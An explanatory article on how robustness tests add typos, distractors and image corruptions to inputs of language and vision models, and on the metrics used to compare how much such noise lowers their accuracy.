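# How input noise affects language and vision models, and what noise tests show about reliability

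## What is input noise, and how do tests produce it?

Input noise is any change to an input that alters its form or adds material without changing the correct answer. Examples include a spelling mistake in a question to a chatbot, grain in a photograph taken in a dim room, and a page about the wrong product in a file given to a model along with a question. Noise can occur in the inputs to language models, which take in text and produce text; image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category such as "toucan"; and vision-language models, which take an image and text together and answer in text.

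Developers mostly score language and vision models on tidy test sets. A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test items it answers correctly. People mistype and cameras shake, so clean accuracy can overstate how well a model will do in daily use. To find out by how much, researchers take items with known answers, make one specific change to each (a perturbation) and score the model again. Chinese researchers often speak of *kang ganrao*, or anti-interference, meaning a model's ability to keep answering correctly when its input contains interfering material.

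A school arithmetic problem shows what such changes look like. It is shortened from *AntIF* (Luo, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a test set of irrelevant and misleading additions.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Clean | Patrick sells 15 cups of lemonade an hour for four hours at $0.50 a cup, then 10 cups an hour for two hours at $0.60. How much does Patrick earn? |
| Mistyped | Patrick sells 15 cups of lemonafe an hour for four hours at $0.50 a cup, then 10 cups an hour for two horus at $0.60. How much does Patrick eanr? |
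| With an irrelevant sentence | Patrick sells 15 cups of lemonade an hour for four hours at $0.50 a cup, then 10 cups an hour for two hours at $0.60. His friend sells 5 cups of iced tea an hour at $1.00. How much does Patrick earn? |

The answer is $42 every time, with $30 from the first four hours and $12 from the last two. The sentence about iced tea is a distractor, which is irrelevant or misleading text added to an input.

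A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with brightness values from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness), usually one each for red, green and blue. In a sharp photograph of a black dog in front of a white wall, a short row of pixels crossing the edge of the dog's back might have the values 0, 0, 0, 255, 255, 255 in each colour. A simple blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, which changes the row to 0, 0, 85, 170, 255, 255. The edge is now more gradual, but anyone can still recognise the dog.

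### From letters and pixels to numbers

A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these units, which are often words or parts of words, using a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an identification number, which the model uses to look up an embedding, a long list of values on which it does all its later computation. A common word usually has its own token, but a string missing from the vocabulary is split into several.

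Typing errors change how a tokenizer splits text. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, give the example of "explains" typed as "expkains". A tokenizer with a single token for the correct word will have none for the misspelling, so it splits the misspelling into pieces, perhaps "exp", "k" and "ains", depending on the tokenizer. This is called fragmentation: a misspelled word becomes more and rarer tokens than the correct word would. Leaving out a whole word disrupts tokenization less, because it removes that word's tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, counted the token changes between a noisy text and its clean original. At the same nominal noise rate, random character errors produced four to ten times as many changes as dropped words did.

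Images go through a similar conversion. Software first resizes the image to dimensions the model accepts. Most current vision-language models then cut it into small square patches, and an encoder turns each patch into a list of values that serves much the same purpose as a token's embedding. A common layout divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The lists then go into the language model together with the embeddings of the question. The convolutional networks that dominated image classification in the 2010s slide small filters over the pixels instead of cutting the image into patches.

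Grain and dim light change the pixel values inside each patch but leave objects where they were. Rotation or stretching moves an object's outline across patch borders. When someone shrinks a picture and enlarges it again, software fills in pixels by interpolation, and the model then resizes the result again. In *VLM-RobustBench*, a test suite for vision-language models, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) hypothesize that this disturbance of patches explains which distortions do the most harm.

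### Random noise, attacks and unfamiliar data

The noise in these examples is accidental. A large related field studies adversarial perturbations, which are small changes an attacker finds by searching for ones that make a particular model fail. "Robustness" on its own may mean resistance to either kind.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper behind the image test set ImageNet-C, put the difference into two formulas. Write f for the classifier, x for an image and y for its correct label. A corruption, c, is a perturbation of an image, such as blur or sensor noise, and C is the collection of corruptions under study. Corruption robustness is then

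E over c drawn from C of [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ],

the chance of a correct answer, averaged over the corruptions. Adversarial robustness is

min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y ),

the chance of a correct answer under the worst small addition δ whose size stays within a budget b. The first quantity is an average and the second a minimum, so a model can do well on the first and very badly on the second. The average also depends on what goes into C and how often. Hendrycks and Dietterich want the frequencies to approximate those in the world, but their test set gives each of its 15 main corruptions equal weight, and frost on the lens counts for as much as a missed focus.

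In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared searched-for edits with random ones. They first picked token positions in a text at random. At each position, they used the model's own gradients, which indicate how its error would respond to a change, to shortlist 50 replacement tokens that should raise the error most. They tried these and kept the most damaging one, provided that it did raise the error. As a control, they put a random token in the same position, so both versions of the text had the same number of edits in the same places. The searched-for replacements did more damage to the output in all six models (four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models). These models are small, and GPT-2 dates from 2019, but a model's score under random edits is not a lower limit on its score under attack, whatever the model's size.

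Whether a perturbation is adversarial depends on how someone chose it, and the edit itself may look the same either way. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a software catalogue of 68 text perturbations, includes replacing a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter. Spoofers use that trick, but Tran counts it as a legitimate robustness test because the text reads as before and carries no added instruction. The catalogue also includes invisible characters that spell out a hidden command, but marks them for exclusion from tests. *AntIF* uses the term "adversarial data" in its English abstract, but its distractors are ordinary noise by this distinction, because a language model generated them from the questions and nobody tuned them against the models under test.

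In natural distribution shift, the inputs come from a new source and nobody has edited them. Saxena and colleagues mention two such image sets: ImageNet-R, which has changes of style and rendition, and ObjectNet, which has unusual viewpoints and backgrounds. A cartoon of a dog has no unaltered version in the original test set. If a model scores lower on cartoons, the style may have caused the errors, or the cartoons may simply be harder to recognise. In a noise test, each altered item is paired with its original, which has the same answer, so any change in the result comes from the alteration or from randomness in the model's output.

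### The correct answer must not change

That comparison only works if y, the correct answer to the input x, is also the correct answer to the altered input. Careless edits break this condition surprisingly easily.

A typo in a number can change a problem's correct answer. Suppose a typing-error program changes 15 cups to 16 in the lemonade problem, so that Patrick now earns $44. A model that reads the altered problem correctly and answers $44 is marked wrong because the answer key still has $42, and the test records a robustness failure where there was none. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, therefore prevent their typo generator, MulTypo, from changing numbers, whether in digits or in words such as "three" and "million". They concede that this makes the noise slightly less realistic, since people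 do mistype numbers.

A typo may also produce another real word. T and R are neighbours on the keyboard, so one slip can turn "Which is heavier, a cat or a piano?" into "Which is heavier, a car or a piano?", which changes the right answer from the piano to the car. Test designers always use the answer to the intended question, relying on the reader to recover the intended word from context. That is often possible, but nothing in this question shows that "car" should be "cat". Japanese has a class of such errors because people type the sound of a word and a conversion program offers characters for it. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, give the example of *kikaigakushuu*, which should become "machine learning" but may come out as "learning opportunities". They include swaps between same-sounding words in their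 tests because the meaning changes, so those items test guessing from context as much as coping with noise.

Deleting a word such as "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, so Tran's routine for dropping small words keeps question words, negations and words that carry logic. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) mostly deletes words that appear on a list of 508 fillers, such as "also" and "actually". Test designers also limit where they add noise. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) adds typos only to the wording of the problem. For programming tasks, it adds them only to the plain-language description, so that the code around it still runs. Mibayashi and Ohshima alter the question but not the answer choices, and Zhao and colleagues leave the task instructions unchanged.

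With images, whether a change preserves the correct answer depends on the question. A mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the correct label for a classifier stays the same. But if a vision-language model is asked which of two cups is on the left, mirroring the picture changes the correct answer. Saxena and colleagues include mirroring, colour inversion and conversion to grey in their suite but keep the questions and answer key fixed. For questions about left and right or about colour, part of the measured loss may therefore come from a flaw in the test rather than in the model.

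Few test designers check how often their edits keep the meaning. Tran, however, asked a language model (Llama-3.3-70B) whether the original and altered text meant the same in 313 pairs. The model rated the meaning as unchanged in all pairs with altered layout or punctuation style, 74% of pairs with word-level changes (which include typing errors), and 15% of pairs with deliberately changed content. The pairs came from only six source texts, so these percentages suggest a problem but give only a rough estimate of its size.

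Luo and colleagues checked their distractors in two ways. First, GPT-4 answered each question with the distractor in place, and they kept the item only if the answer still matched the key. This removed distractors that misled GPT-4 as well as those that really changed the correct answer, so the remaining set was milder. People with university degrees then reviewed 1,464 of the remaining items and accepted about 90% overall, but only 82% of those that presented a rumour. If one distractor in ten does change the correct answer, a flawless model could lose up to ten points against the original key, so a small drop on such a test may not reflect model errors.

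### How tests make noisy text

Typing errors are the most common kind of textual noise in these tests, and there are four basic operations. Zhao and colleagues illustrate them on the linguists' sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", with "smell" in place of "sleep":

- Substitution puts a neighbouring key in place of the intended one ("ideaa").
- Insertion adds a stray character after a correct one ("greenm").
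- Deletion leaves a character out ("coorless").
- A swap, or transposition, reverses two adjacent characters ("furioulsy").

Studies apply the same operation in different ways. Zhu and colleagues swap any two adjacent characters in a word. Zhao and colleagues allow a swap only if a touch typist would use different hands for the two keys, because such errors tend to arise that way, and they use the real keyboard layout for each of their twelve languages. Tao and colleagues also use keyboard slips, but their main character noise replaces a letter with a random one, an error typists don't regularly make.

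A worked example shows the procedure. Take the ten-word sentence "The train to Leeds leaves from platform four after lunch" and a noise rate of one word in ten. Ten words times 0.1 gives one word to alter. In the simplest design each word has the same chance. Zhao and colleagues instead weight each word by the square root of its length, because long words attract more errors. "Platform" has eight letters and "to" has two, so "platform" is √8/√2 = 2 times as likely to come up. "Four" is a number and exempt. Say that the draw falls on "platform", then on the sixth letter, then on substitution. The key next to O is P, and the result is:

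The train to Leeds leaves from platfprm four after lunch.

One word in ten is now wrong, but only one letter in 47. "10% noise" therefore means more damage in studies that count characters instead of words. When Tao and colleagues set a character rate of 10%, each letter has a 10% chance of being replaced. An eight-letter word then stays intact with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and nearly four of the ten words in the Leeds sentence would be damaged on average. This difference presumably explains part of the four-to-tenfold gap that Tao and colleagues report between character errors and dropped words.

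Unlike typing errors, errors in scanned documents come from characters that look alike. Tests imitate them by swapping the letter l for the digit 1, or the pair rn for m. Swapping l and 1 can make the answer key wrong when a question depends on a quantity. Speech transcription confuses sounds and keeps hesitations. Zhu and colleagues imitate hesitations by adding "um" and "you know" at natural pauses, which lengthens the text but leaves the original words intact. This comparison helps them separate the effect of extra length from the effect of misspelling.

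Simulating typos in Japanese takes more steps, because people make them while typing Roman letters, before software converts the letters into Japanese characters. Mibayashi and Ohshima turn the text back into Roman letters, swap two letters or replace one, and convert the result again. For example, swapping the last two letters of *sanka* ("participation") gives *sanak*, which the conversion program turns into a meaningless string. They also simulate typing an English word with the Japanese input mode still on.

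Tao and colleagues add noise to whole words by deleting each one with a fixed probability. Chan and colleagues replace words at random, swap them for dictionary synonyms, or scramble the tokens within a stretch of text. Random deletion and scrambling can ruin a question, but they are defensible in these two studies because neither scores its language models against an answer key. Tao and colleagues compare a model's next-token probabilities before and after the noise, while Chan and colleagues measure how well the model predicts the text and how much its output changes. These measurements show how sensitive a model is to noise, but not how often it is wrong.

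Distractors add text without changing the original. Luo and colleagues add four kinds to the end of the background passage: a name that differs by a letter or so ("Bubblemum Alley" for the real Bubblegum Alley), another thing of the same type (a BMW in a question about a Mercedes), a false rumour, and irrelevant numbers, as in the iced tea example.

Broader catalogues also include changes that are not errors. Some of Tran's 68 perturbations, which fall into 11 families, only change capitalization, add blank lines before the question, or rephrase it. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) likewise group many rewordings and reformattings that keep the meaning. These changes fit the definition of input noise because they alter the form of the input without changing the correct answer, although people would not ordinarily call a paraphrase noisy.

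### How tests make noisy images

The simplest corruption adds a random number to every pixel. In a formula,

x' = clip(x + e), with e drawn from N(0, s²).

Here x is the pixel's value on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and e is a draw from the normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The clip operation keeps the result on that scale by setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. This is Gaussian noise, and it resembles the grain that cameras produce in poor light.

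YAMLE, a software library that contains an adaptation of the ImageNet-C code, lists five strengths for images of ordinary size: s = 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. A light grey pixel with the value 200 out of 255 has x = 0.784. If the random draw lands 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, then at the mildest strength e = 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.048, and the pixel moves to 0.832, or about 212. At the strongest, e = 0.6 × 0.38 = 0.228, and the sum is 1.012, which is clipped to 1, so the pixel becomes 255. A draw equally far below the mean at that strength would lower the pixel to about 142. Because of clipping, heavy noise darkens bright areas on average and lightens dark ones. The program draws a separate number for each colour channel of each pixel, which is why the grain looks coloured.

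Other corruptions need more steps, and the table lists the main groups. The last column gives the mildest and strongest settings that Saxena and colleagues use.

| Group | What it imitates | Procedure | Mildest to strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Dim light, bit errors | Add random values, or turn scattered pixels black or white | Gaussian s from 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Blur | Missed focus, a moving camera, frosted glass | Average each pixel with neighbours in a disc or along a line | Defocus radius from 1 to 5 pixels |
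| Weather | Fog, frost, snow, rain | Lay a generated pattern or a stored frost image over the picture | Fog opacity from 0.2 to 1.0 |
| Compression | Small JPEG files | Save at low quality and reopen | JPEG quality from 80 to 20 |
| Colour change | Different light or camera settings | Scale brightness, contrast, saturation or hue | Brightness from 0.7 to 0.1 of the original |
| Geometric distortion | A tilted camera, a warped surface | Rotate, shear, or stretch small regions | Rotation from 5 to 30 degrees |
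| Resampling | Thumbnails and enlargements | Change the size and fill in pixels by interpolation | Enlargement from 1.5 to 6 times |
| Occlusion | An object in front of the lens | Cover part of the picture | Random mask from 5% to 25% of the area |

Some types of noise take several steps to produce. For glass blur, the YAMLE code blurs the image slightly, swaps pixels with randomly chosen near neighbours, and blurs it again. For snow, it generates a layer of random values, enlarges it, removes everything below a threshold so that only flecks remain, and smears the flecks diagonally. It then whitens the image and adds the layer twice, the second time upside down. Zoom blur is the average of increasingly enlarged copies of the image.

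The groups overlap somewhat in practice. Hendrycks and Dietterich store the ImageNet-C test images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage.

### Severity, seeds and real errors

Severity is how strongly a test applies a perturbation. ImageNet-C has five levels for each corruption, and Saxena and colleagues use three. In text tests, severity is usually a rate. Zhu and colleagues alter 5, 10, 20 or 30% of words, while Zhao and colleagues go up to 70%. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* instead alters a fixed number of words, 4 or 16, capped at the length of the prompt. The 16-word setting would change every word of the Leeds sentence but only 8% of a 200-word prompt.

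Severity labels do not carry over from one test to another. Saxena and colleagues, who chose their levels independently, call Gaussian noise at s = 0.10 high severity, but that setting lies between the first and second of the five levels in the YAMLE version of ImageNet-C. Their "high" setting for JPEG compression, quality 20, also lies between the first two YAMLE levels, which are 25 and 18. A claim that a model "withstands severe noise" therefore means little without the noise setting.

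A severity level can combine several settings. Glass blur in the YAMLE code has three: the width of the blur, the distance that pixels may move, and the number of rounds of swapping. As severity rises from one to five, the number of rounds goes 2, 1, 3, 2, 2. The designers ordered the levels by their judgement of what looks worse, and a model's performance may not decline in the same order.

Since most perturbations involve chance, a test also needs a seed, the number that starts a computer's random generator. The same seed produces the same typos or the same grain each time. Saxena and colleagues derive a separate seed for each picture from its position in the test set, so every model is tested on identical noise and no two pictures share a pattern. Tran makes the altered text depend only on the original, the name of the perturbation, its settings and the seed, so that another laboratory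 can reproduce it exactly. Exact reproduction is impossible for the perturbations in the catalogue that use a language model to rewrite the text, and Tran does not promise it for them.

A test needs fewer random seeds when it already averages over many inputs. Tao and colleagues averaged each curve over more than 1,000 texts and found that a new seed changed the result by less than 0.3% in relative terms, so they used one seed for the main measurements. They used ten for a more delicate comparison of results before and after training. Zhu and colleagues repeated every experiment with three seeds, which also changed the sample of questions, and reported a spread typically below one percentage point.

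A fixed seed makes a noise test repeatable, but the results still depend on the noise that seed happens to produce. Saxena and colleagues use one draw per picture and argue that odd patterns in their results show true model behaviour, not sampling variance, because the corruptions are deterministic once the seed is set. This does not follow, because a different seed might have produced a different pattern. On their samples of 532 and 869 questions, differences of about a point could easily be due to chance.

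The remaining choice is whether to simulate errors or use real ones. Mibayashi and Ohshima point to collections of real typos from the revision histories of Wikipedia and the code-sharing site GitHub, which pair each error with its later correction. They also cite READIN, a Chinese benchmark with realistic input-method and speech-recognition errors. But the two typo collections are meant for training and testing spelling correction. They contain misspelled sentences but no questions with known answers, so they cannot be used to test whether a typo makes a model answer wrongly. Real blurred photographs are similarly hard to use, because there is seldom a sharp version of the same scene for comparison. Simulation gives the tester a clean original, a known amount of noise and as many items as the budget allows, and nearly all the tests in this field rely on it.

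Generated typos are less realistic than human ones, and Zhao and colleagues tried to measure the gap. They showed readers sentences with typos from their keyboard-based generator and from a naive one that ignores the layout of the keys. English readers judged 10 of 15 sentences natural with the keyboard-based typos and fewer than 5 with the naive ones, but in Arabic the keyboard-based generator did no better. The models also performed better on the keyboard-based typos, possibly because similar human errors occur in their training text. A test that changes letters at random is therefore likely to overstate how much ordinary typos hurt performance.

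## How is sensitivity to noise measured and compared across models?

Most noise tests give each model two scores, one on clean items and one on noisy items. Researchers combine these scores in different ways, and which of two models looks more robust can depend on the method. For example, two hypothetical models might answer the same 100 four-option questions. Model A gets 90 right on the clean questions and 75 on the noisy ones, while Model B gets 45 and 33, respectively.

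### Drops in points, in proportion and above chance

The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy under noise, in percentage points. B looks slightly more robust by this measure, but its clean accuracy was also much lower, so it had less accuracy to lose. The relative drop accounts for this by dividing the accuracy drop by clean accuracy. A model that cannot read the questions will still get about 25 of them right by guessing, so the drop above chance instead divides the accuracy drop by clean accuracy minus the guessing score.

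| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | clean − noisy | 90 − 75 = 15 points | 45 − 33 = 12 points |
| Relative drop | (clean − noisy) / clean | 15/90 = 17% | 12/45 = 27% |
| Drop above chance | (clean − noisy) / (clean − chance) | 15/65 = 23% | 12/20 = 60% |

On the last line B has lost more than half of what it could do beyond guessing, and A less than a quarter.

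All three measures can be misleading. A model that guesses even without noise has an accuracy drop of about zero, which looks like perfect robustness. The relative drop includes lucky guesses in the model's original ability. The drop above chance corrects for luck but becomes erratic when a model is barely better than guessing. A fall from 30 to 27 correct answers is also a 60% loss, though the difference is only three questions. The loss can exceed 100% if a misleading sentence pushes accuracy below chance by steering the model towards a particular wrong option.

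Counting errors instead of correct answers changes the comparison again. A's errors rise from 10 to 25, a factor of 2.5, while B's rise from 55 to 67, a factor of 1.2. Someone who relies on A and seldom checks its answers may care most about this ratio.

Vision-language models need a different correction because they can answer some questions about a picture without seeing it. Saxena and colleagues therefore also run every model once with the images removed. Visual gain is clean accuracy minus accuracy without images, and relative corruption error is the accuracy drop divided by visual gain. If model A answered 90 of 100 questions correctly with clean images, 75 with distorted images and 40 with no images, its visual gain would be 50 points and its relative corruption error would be 15/50, or 30%. An error of 100% means the model does no better with distorted images than with none.

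This measure has the same weakness as the drop above chance. The smallest visual gain in the study is 7.1 points, for one model on a sample of 532 exam-style questions. Sampling error on that gain is several points either way, so the ratio could easily be half or twice the reported figure.

### Counting the answers that change

Two totals cannot show what happened to individual questions. Suppose that noise turned 20 of A's right answers wrong and 5 of its wrong answers right:

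| Model A | Right under noise | Wrong under noise |
|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 70 (N_TT) | 20 (N_TF) |
| Wrong when clean | 5 (N_FT) | 5 (N_FF) |

The accuracy drop is the difference between the two kinds of change, 20 − 5 = 15 points. Luo and colleagues add the interference error rate, which is the share of originally correct answers that turn wrong:

N_TF / (N_TT + N_TF) = 20 / (70 + 20) = 22%.

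They introduced this rate when they extended their tests from arithmetic to law, medicine and science, because their models' clean scores differed so much that the drops were hard to compare. The rate also shows damage that the net figure hides. If A answers a question correctly, it has a 22% chance of getting the same question wrong after a typing error, but the net figure offsets these losses with the five questions that A now gets right. Because the rate leaves out those five improvements, a model that changes its answers at random scores badly even if its accuracy stays the same.

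Hendrycks and Dietterich measure how often a classifier's label changes, without checking whether the label is correct. From each photograph they made a sequence of more than 30 frames, for example by tilting or brightening the picture slightly more each time. The flip probability is the share of frames on which the classifier's label differs from its label for the previous frame. For random grain, where successive frames have no natural order, they compare each noisy frame with the clean original. ResNet-18, a widely used classifier, changed its label between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time as the picture gradually changed size. A model's flip rate is its flip probability divided by that of AlexNet, a 2012 network used as the reference. A classifier that gives every picture the same label has a flip rate of zero, so the measure is only useful alongside accuracy.

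Saxena and colleagues use "flip rate" differently, to mean the share of all questions whose answers change from right to wrong, which is 20% for A. If A also switched from one wrong option to another on two of the five questions it got wrong both times, it changed 27 answers in all, and its flip probability as defined earlier would be 27%. Three papers could therefore report 20%, 22% and 27% for the same set of answers.

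### Errors relative to a reference model

Some corruptions are harder than others, and a plain average over 15 of them mixes easy and hard tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for difficulty by comparing each model's errors with AlexNet's. Write E(s,c) for a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, from 1 to 5. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [ E(1,c) + … + E(5,c) ] / [ the same sum for AlexNet ],

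and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions. A model that makes as many errors as AlexNet scores 100%, and lower is better. The relative version subtracts each model's clean error from every term before dividing:

relative CE(c) = [ sum over s of (E(s,c) − E(clean)) ] / [ the same sum for AlexNet ].

The two versions can rank models in opposite orders. If B stands in for AlexNet, with one corruption at one severity, A's corruption error is its 25 errors under noise divided by B's 67, or 37%, which looks excellent. But noise added 15 errors for A and 12 for B, so A's relative corruption error is 15/12, or 125%. The same happens with ResNet-50, a stronger relative of ResNet-18. Its mCE is 76.7%, well below AlexNet's 100%, but its relative mCE is 105.0%. It makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on damaged pictures mainly because it makes fewer mistakes on all pictures.

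Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives the corruptions unequal weights. If AlexNet gets 50% wrong on one corruption and 90% wrong on another, cutting a model's error rate by ten points lowers its corruption error by 20 points on the first but only 11 on the second. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), a paper on a training method, therefore reports the plain average error beside mCE. It also notes that research groups have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways and states whose AlexNet figures it uses. mCE values from different papers may not be comparable to the last decimal place.

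The choice of reference model matters even more when it changes between test sets. Saxena and colleagues use as the reference the model with the lowest clean accuracy on each set, so a score of 100% means matching Gemma-3-12B on one set and Molmo2-8B on the other. Their two normalised measures also rank models differently. On the exam-style questions, Qwen3-VL-4B ranks first of nine by relative corruption error but sixth by mCE.

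### Fitting a curve to many noise levels

A single noise level says little about what happens at others. Tao and colleagues measure 13 levels, from no noise to half of all letters or words, and fit a curve:

q(e) / q(0) = A·exp(−k·e) + (1 − A).

Here e is the noise rate, q(e) is the score at that rate, and k is the decay rate, which is higher for a model whose score falls faster. The amplitude A (unrelated to model A) is the share of the clean score that noise can eventually remove. The remaining share, 1 − A, is the floor below which the score does not fall.

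For the invented models, suppose the noise altered one word in ten, so e = 0.1, and very heavy noise would reduce both models to guessing, which scores 25. The floor is then 25/90 of the clean score for model A and 25/45 for model B. With those floors, exp(−k·e) equals the share of the above-chance score that remains, which is 50/65 for A and 8/20 for B, so k is 2.6 for A and 9.2 for B.

Fits to real data must also estimate the floor, and different combinations of floor and decay rate can produce nearly the same curve at low noise. A curve with A = 1 and k = 1.5 leaves 86% of the clean score at 10% noise, and one with A = 0.6 and k = 2.5 leaves 87%. The two are hard to distinguish there, but at 50% noise they leave 47% and 57%. Tao and colleagues avoided this problem for sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, because the fitted amplitude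 was close to 1 for all nine. For 18 language models, the amplitude ranged from 0.53 to 0.75, so they had to divide it out before comparing decay rates.

They also tested whether a simple exponential fits by replacing k·e with (k·e)^β. If β = 1, each further bit of noise removes the same proportion of what is left. For character noise β was 0.96, which is compatible with 1, and for dropped words it was 1.18 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.33). An exponent above 1 means that the curve starts flatter and then steepens, which contradicts their explanation that the first few missing words do disproportionate damage.

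Tao and colleagues measure how closely several models' curves agree with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across models divided by their mean, averaged over the noise levels. A second measure, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in responses to noise that is due to differences between models. They calculate it sentence by sentence. With whole-test averages, the result would have depended on the size of the test, because drawing new random noise changed the average by about 7% with 50 sentence pairs but only 2.3% with 1,379.

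### Comparing output probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and noise can shift those probabilities without changing the answer. Tao and colleagues measure the shift with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the distribution after clean text, Q is the distribution after noisy text and M is their average, then

JS = ½ Σ P·ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q·ln(Q/M),

where the sums run over all tokens. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and ln 2, or 0.693, when they have no token in common. The score they fit to the curve is 1 − JS.

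Divergence is a poor guide to how many answers will be wrong. If noise moves the probability of "yes" on a yes-or-no question from 51% to 49%, the model's preferred answer changes, but the divergence is only 0.0002. If "yes" instead falls from 97% to 60%, the divergence is 0.12, but the preferred answer is still "yes". Measuring divergence also requires the model's full list of probabilities, which companies that sell access to their models generally do not provide.

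With natural logarithms, JS cannot exceed 0.693, so 1 − JS cannot fall below 0.307. Yet the highest fitted amplitude among the 18 models, 0.75, implies a floor of 0.25, which is impossible. This suggests that noise levels up to 50% are not enough to determine the amplitude precisely.

### What a fair comparison needs

With 100 questions, much of the difference between A and B could be luck. The standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side. A's clean accuracy is therefore 90 ± 6 points and its noisy accuracy is 75 ± 8. If the clean and noisy tests had used different questions, the drop would be 15 ± 10 points.

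Using the same questions in both versions, a paired design, usually narrows this, because only questions whose result changed contribute to the error:

standard error of the drop = √( N_TF + N_FT − (N_TF − N_FT)²/n ) / n.

For A, the standard error is √(25 − 2.25)/100, or 4.8 points, so the interval for the drop in accuracy is 15 ± 9 points. Pairing narrows the interval only a little here because noise changed so many of A's answers. If noise had turned 15 right answers wrong and no wrong answers right, the interval would be 15 ± 7 points.

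Pairing also allows a simple test of whether noise had an effect. If it had none, each of the 25 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur about once in 250 tests. So noise almost certainly hurt A. It is far less certain that noise hurt A more than B. If B had 17 changes from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, the two drops would differ by 3 points, with an interval of ± 13. Shrinking that interval to ± 3 would take about 1,850 questions if the two models' changes are unrelated.

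Averaging over several random seeds reduces the variation from where the noise falls, but not the variation from which questions are in the test. Running ten seeds on 100 questions takes as much compute as running one seed on 1,000 questions, and usually gives a less precise estimate of the average drop in performance.

Models may also give different answers to identical inputs. Chatbots normally choose each token partly at random, and even with that randomness turned off, small rounding differences on a busy server can change a close decision. Running the clean questions twice shows how much this matters. Suppose A's second clean run turns 6 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right. Its accuracy is still 90 and its drop is zero, but its interference error rate is 6/90, or 7%, without any interference. Nearly a third of the 20 harmful changes in the noisy run would then probably have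 happened anyway. The accuracy drop needs no such correction on average, because random changes in the two directions cancel out.

Luo and colleagues did something close to this with Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023. They ran the clean questions five times and separated those the model always got right from those it got right one to four times. Averaged over three test sets, distractors produced an interference error rate of 27% on the stable questions and 53% on the unstable ones. Much of the 53% may not be due to distractors, since a question that the model gets right in three runs out of five will be wrong 40% of the time without them. The 27% is better evidence of interference, but five correct runs don't guarantee that a question is stable, since one that the model gets right 90% of the time still has a 59% chance of passing that filter.

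### Why worst cases look worse than they are

An average over many kinds of noise can hide one that severely reduces a model's accuracy. Saxena and colleagues therefore report the worst-case drop, the largest accuracy drop across all 133 combinations of distortion and strength in their suite. This measure is useful to someone deploying a model, but the largest of many uncertain estimates tends to be inflated by chance.

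A model tested on 100 questions would have an expected worst-case drop of about 8 points even if none of the 133 settings harmed it on average. This assumes that in each setting, about 5 answers change from right to wrong by chance and about 5 change from wrong to right. The measured drop then varies around zero with a standard deviation of √10, or 3.2 points, and the largest of 133 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. With the same rates of change, the expected worst-case drop would be 3.6 points on 532 questions and 2.8 on 869, the sizes of the two samples that Saxena and colleagues used.

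The largest worst-case drops, 26 points and more, are far bigger than selecting the worst setting could produce by itself, but the smallest are more doubtful. Two models have a worst-case drop of 5.6 points on the 532 questions. In an average setting, about 5% of their answers switched between right and wrong, which is enough for selection alone to add around 2.5 points. Selection adds somewhat less if the settings overlap, as three strengths of the same blur do. A tester can remove this bias by finding the worst setting on half of the questions and measuring its drop on the other half.

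A related measure, the severe-failure rate, is the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. This threshold is 9 points for model A but only 3.3 points, or 18 questions out of 532, for a model with a clean accuracy of 33%, so weak models exceed it by chance more easily.

### Splitting the variance between difficulty and wording

*Brittlebench* approaches the problem from another direction. Instead of asking how far the average falls, it asks why a model gets some items right and others wrong: because some questions are harder, or because some versions of the same question are worded or typed differently. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let every question appear in several versions, including the original. The total variance of Y then splits exactly into two parts:

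Var(Y) = Var over questions [ mean of Y over versions ] + mean over questions [ Var of Y over versions ].

One part of the variance comes from task difficulty and the other from prompt sensitivity. A model's brittleness score is the share of its total variance that comes from prompt sensitivity, after summing the variances over all test sets.

With two versions per question, model A's result changed on 25 of the 100 questions. Each change has a variance of 1/4, so A's prompt sensitivity is 0.25 × 1/4 = 0.0625. A is right 82.5% of the time, which makes its total variance 0.825 × 0.175 = 0.144. Dividing the sensitivity by the total variance gives a brittleness score of 43%. For B, with 22 changes, the score is 0.055/0.238, or 23%. A's score is nearly twice as high with only three more changes because A gets most questions right in both versions, so differences in difficulty between questions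 add less to its total variance.

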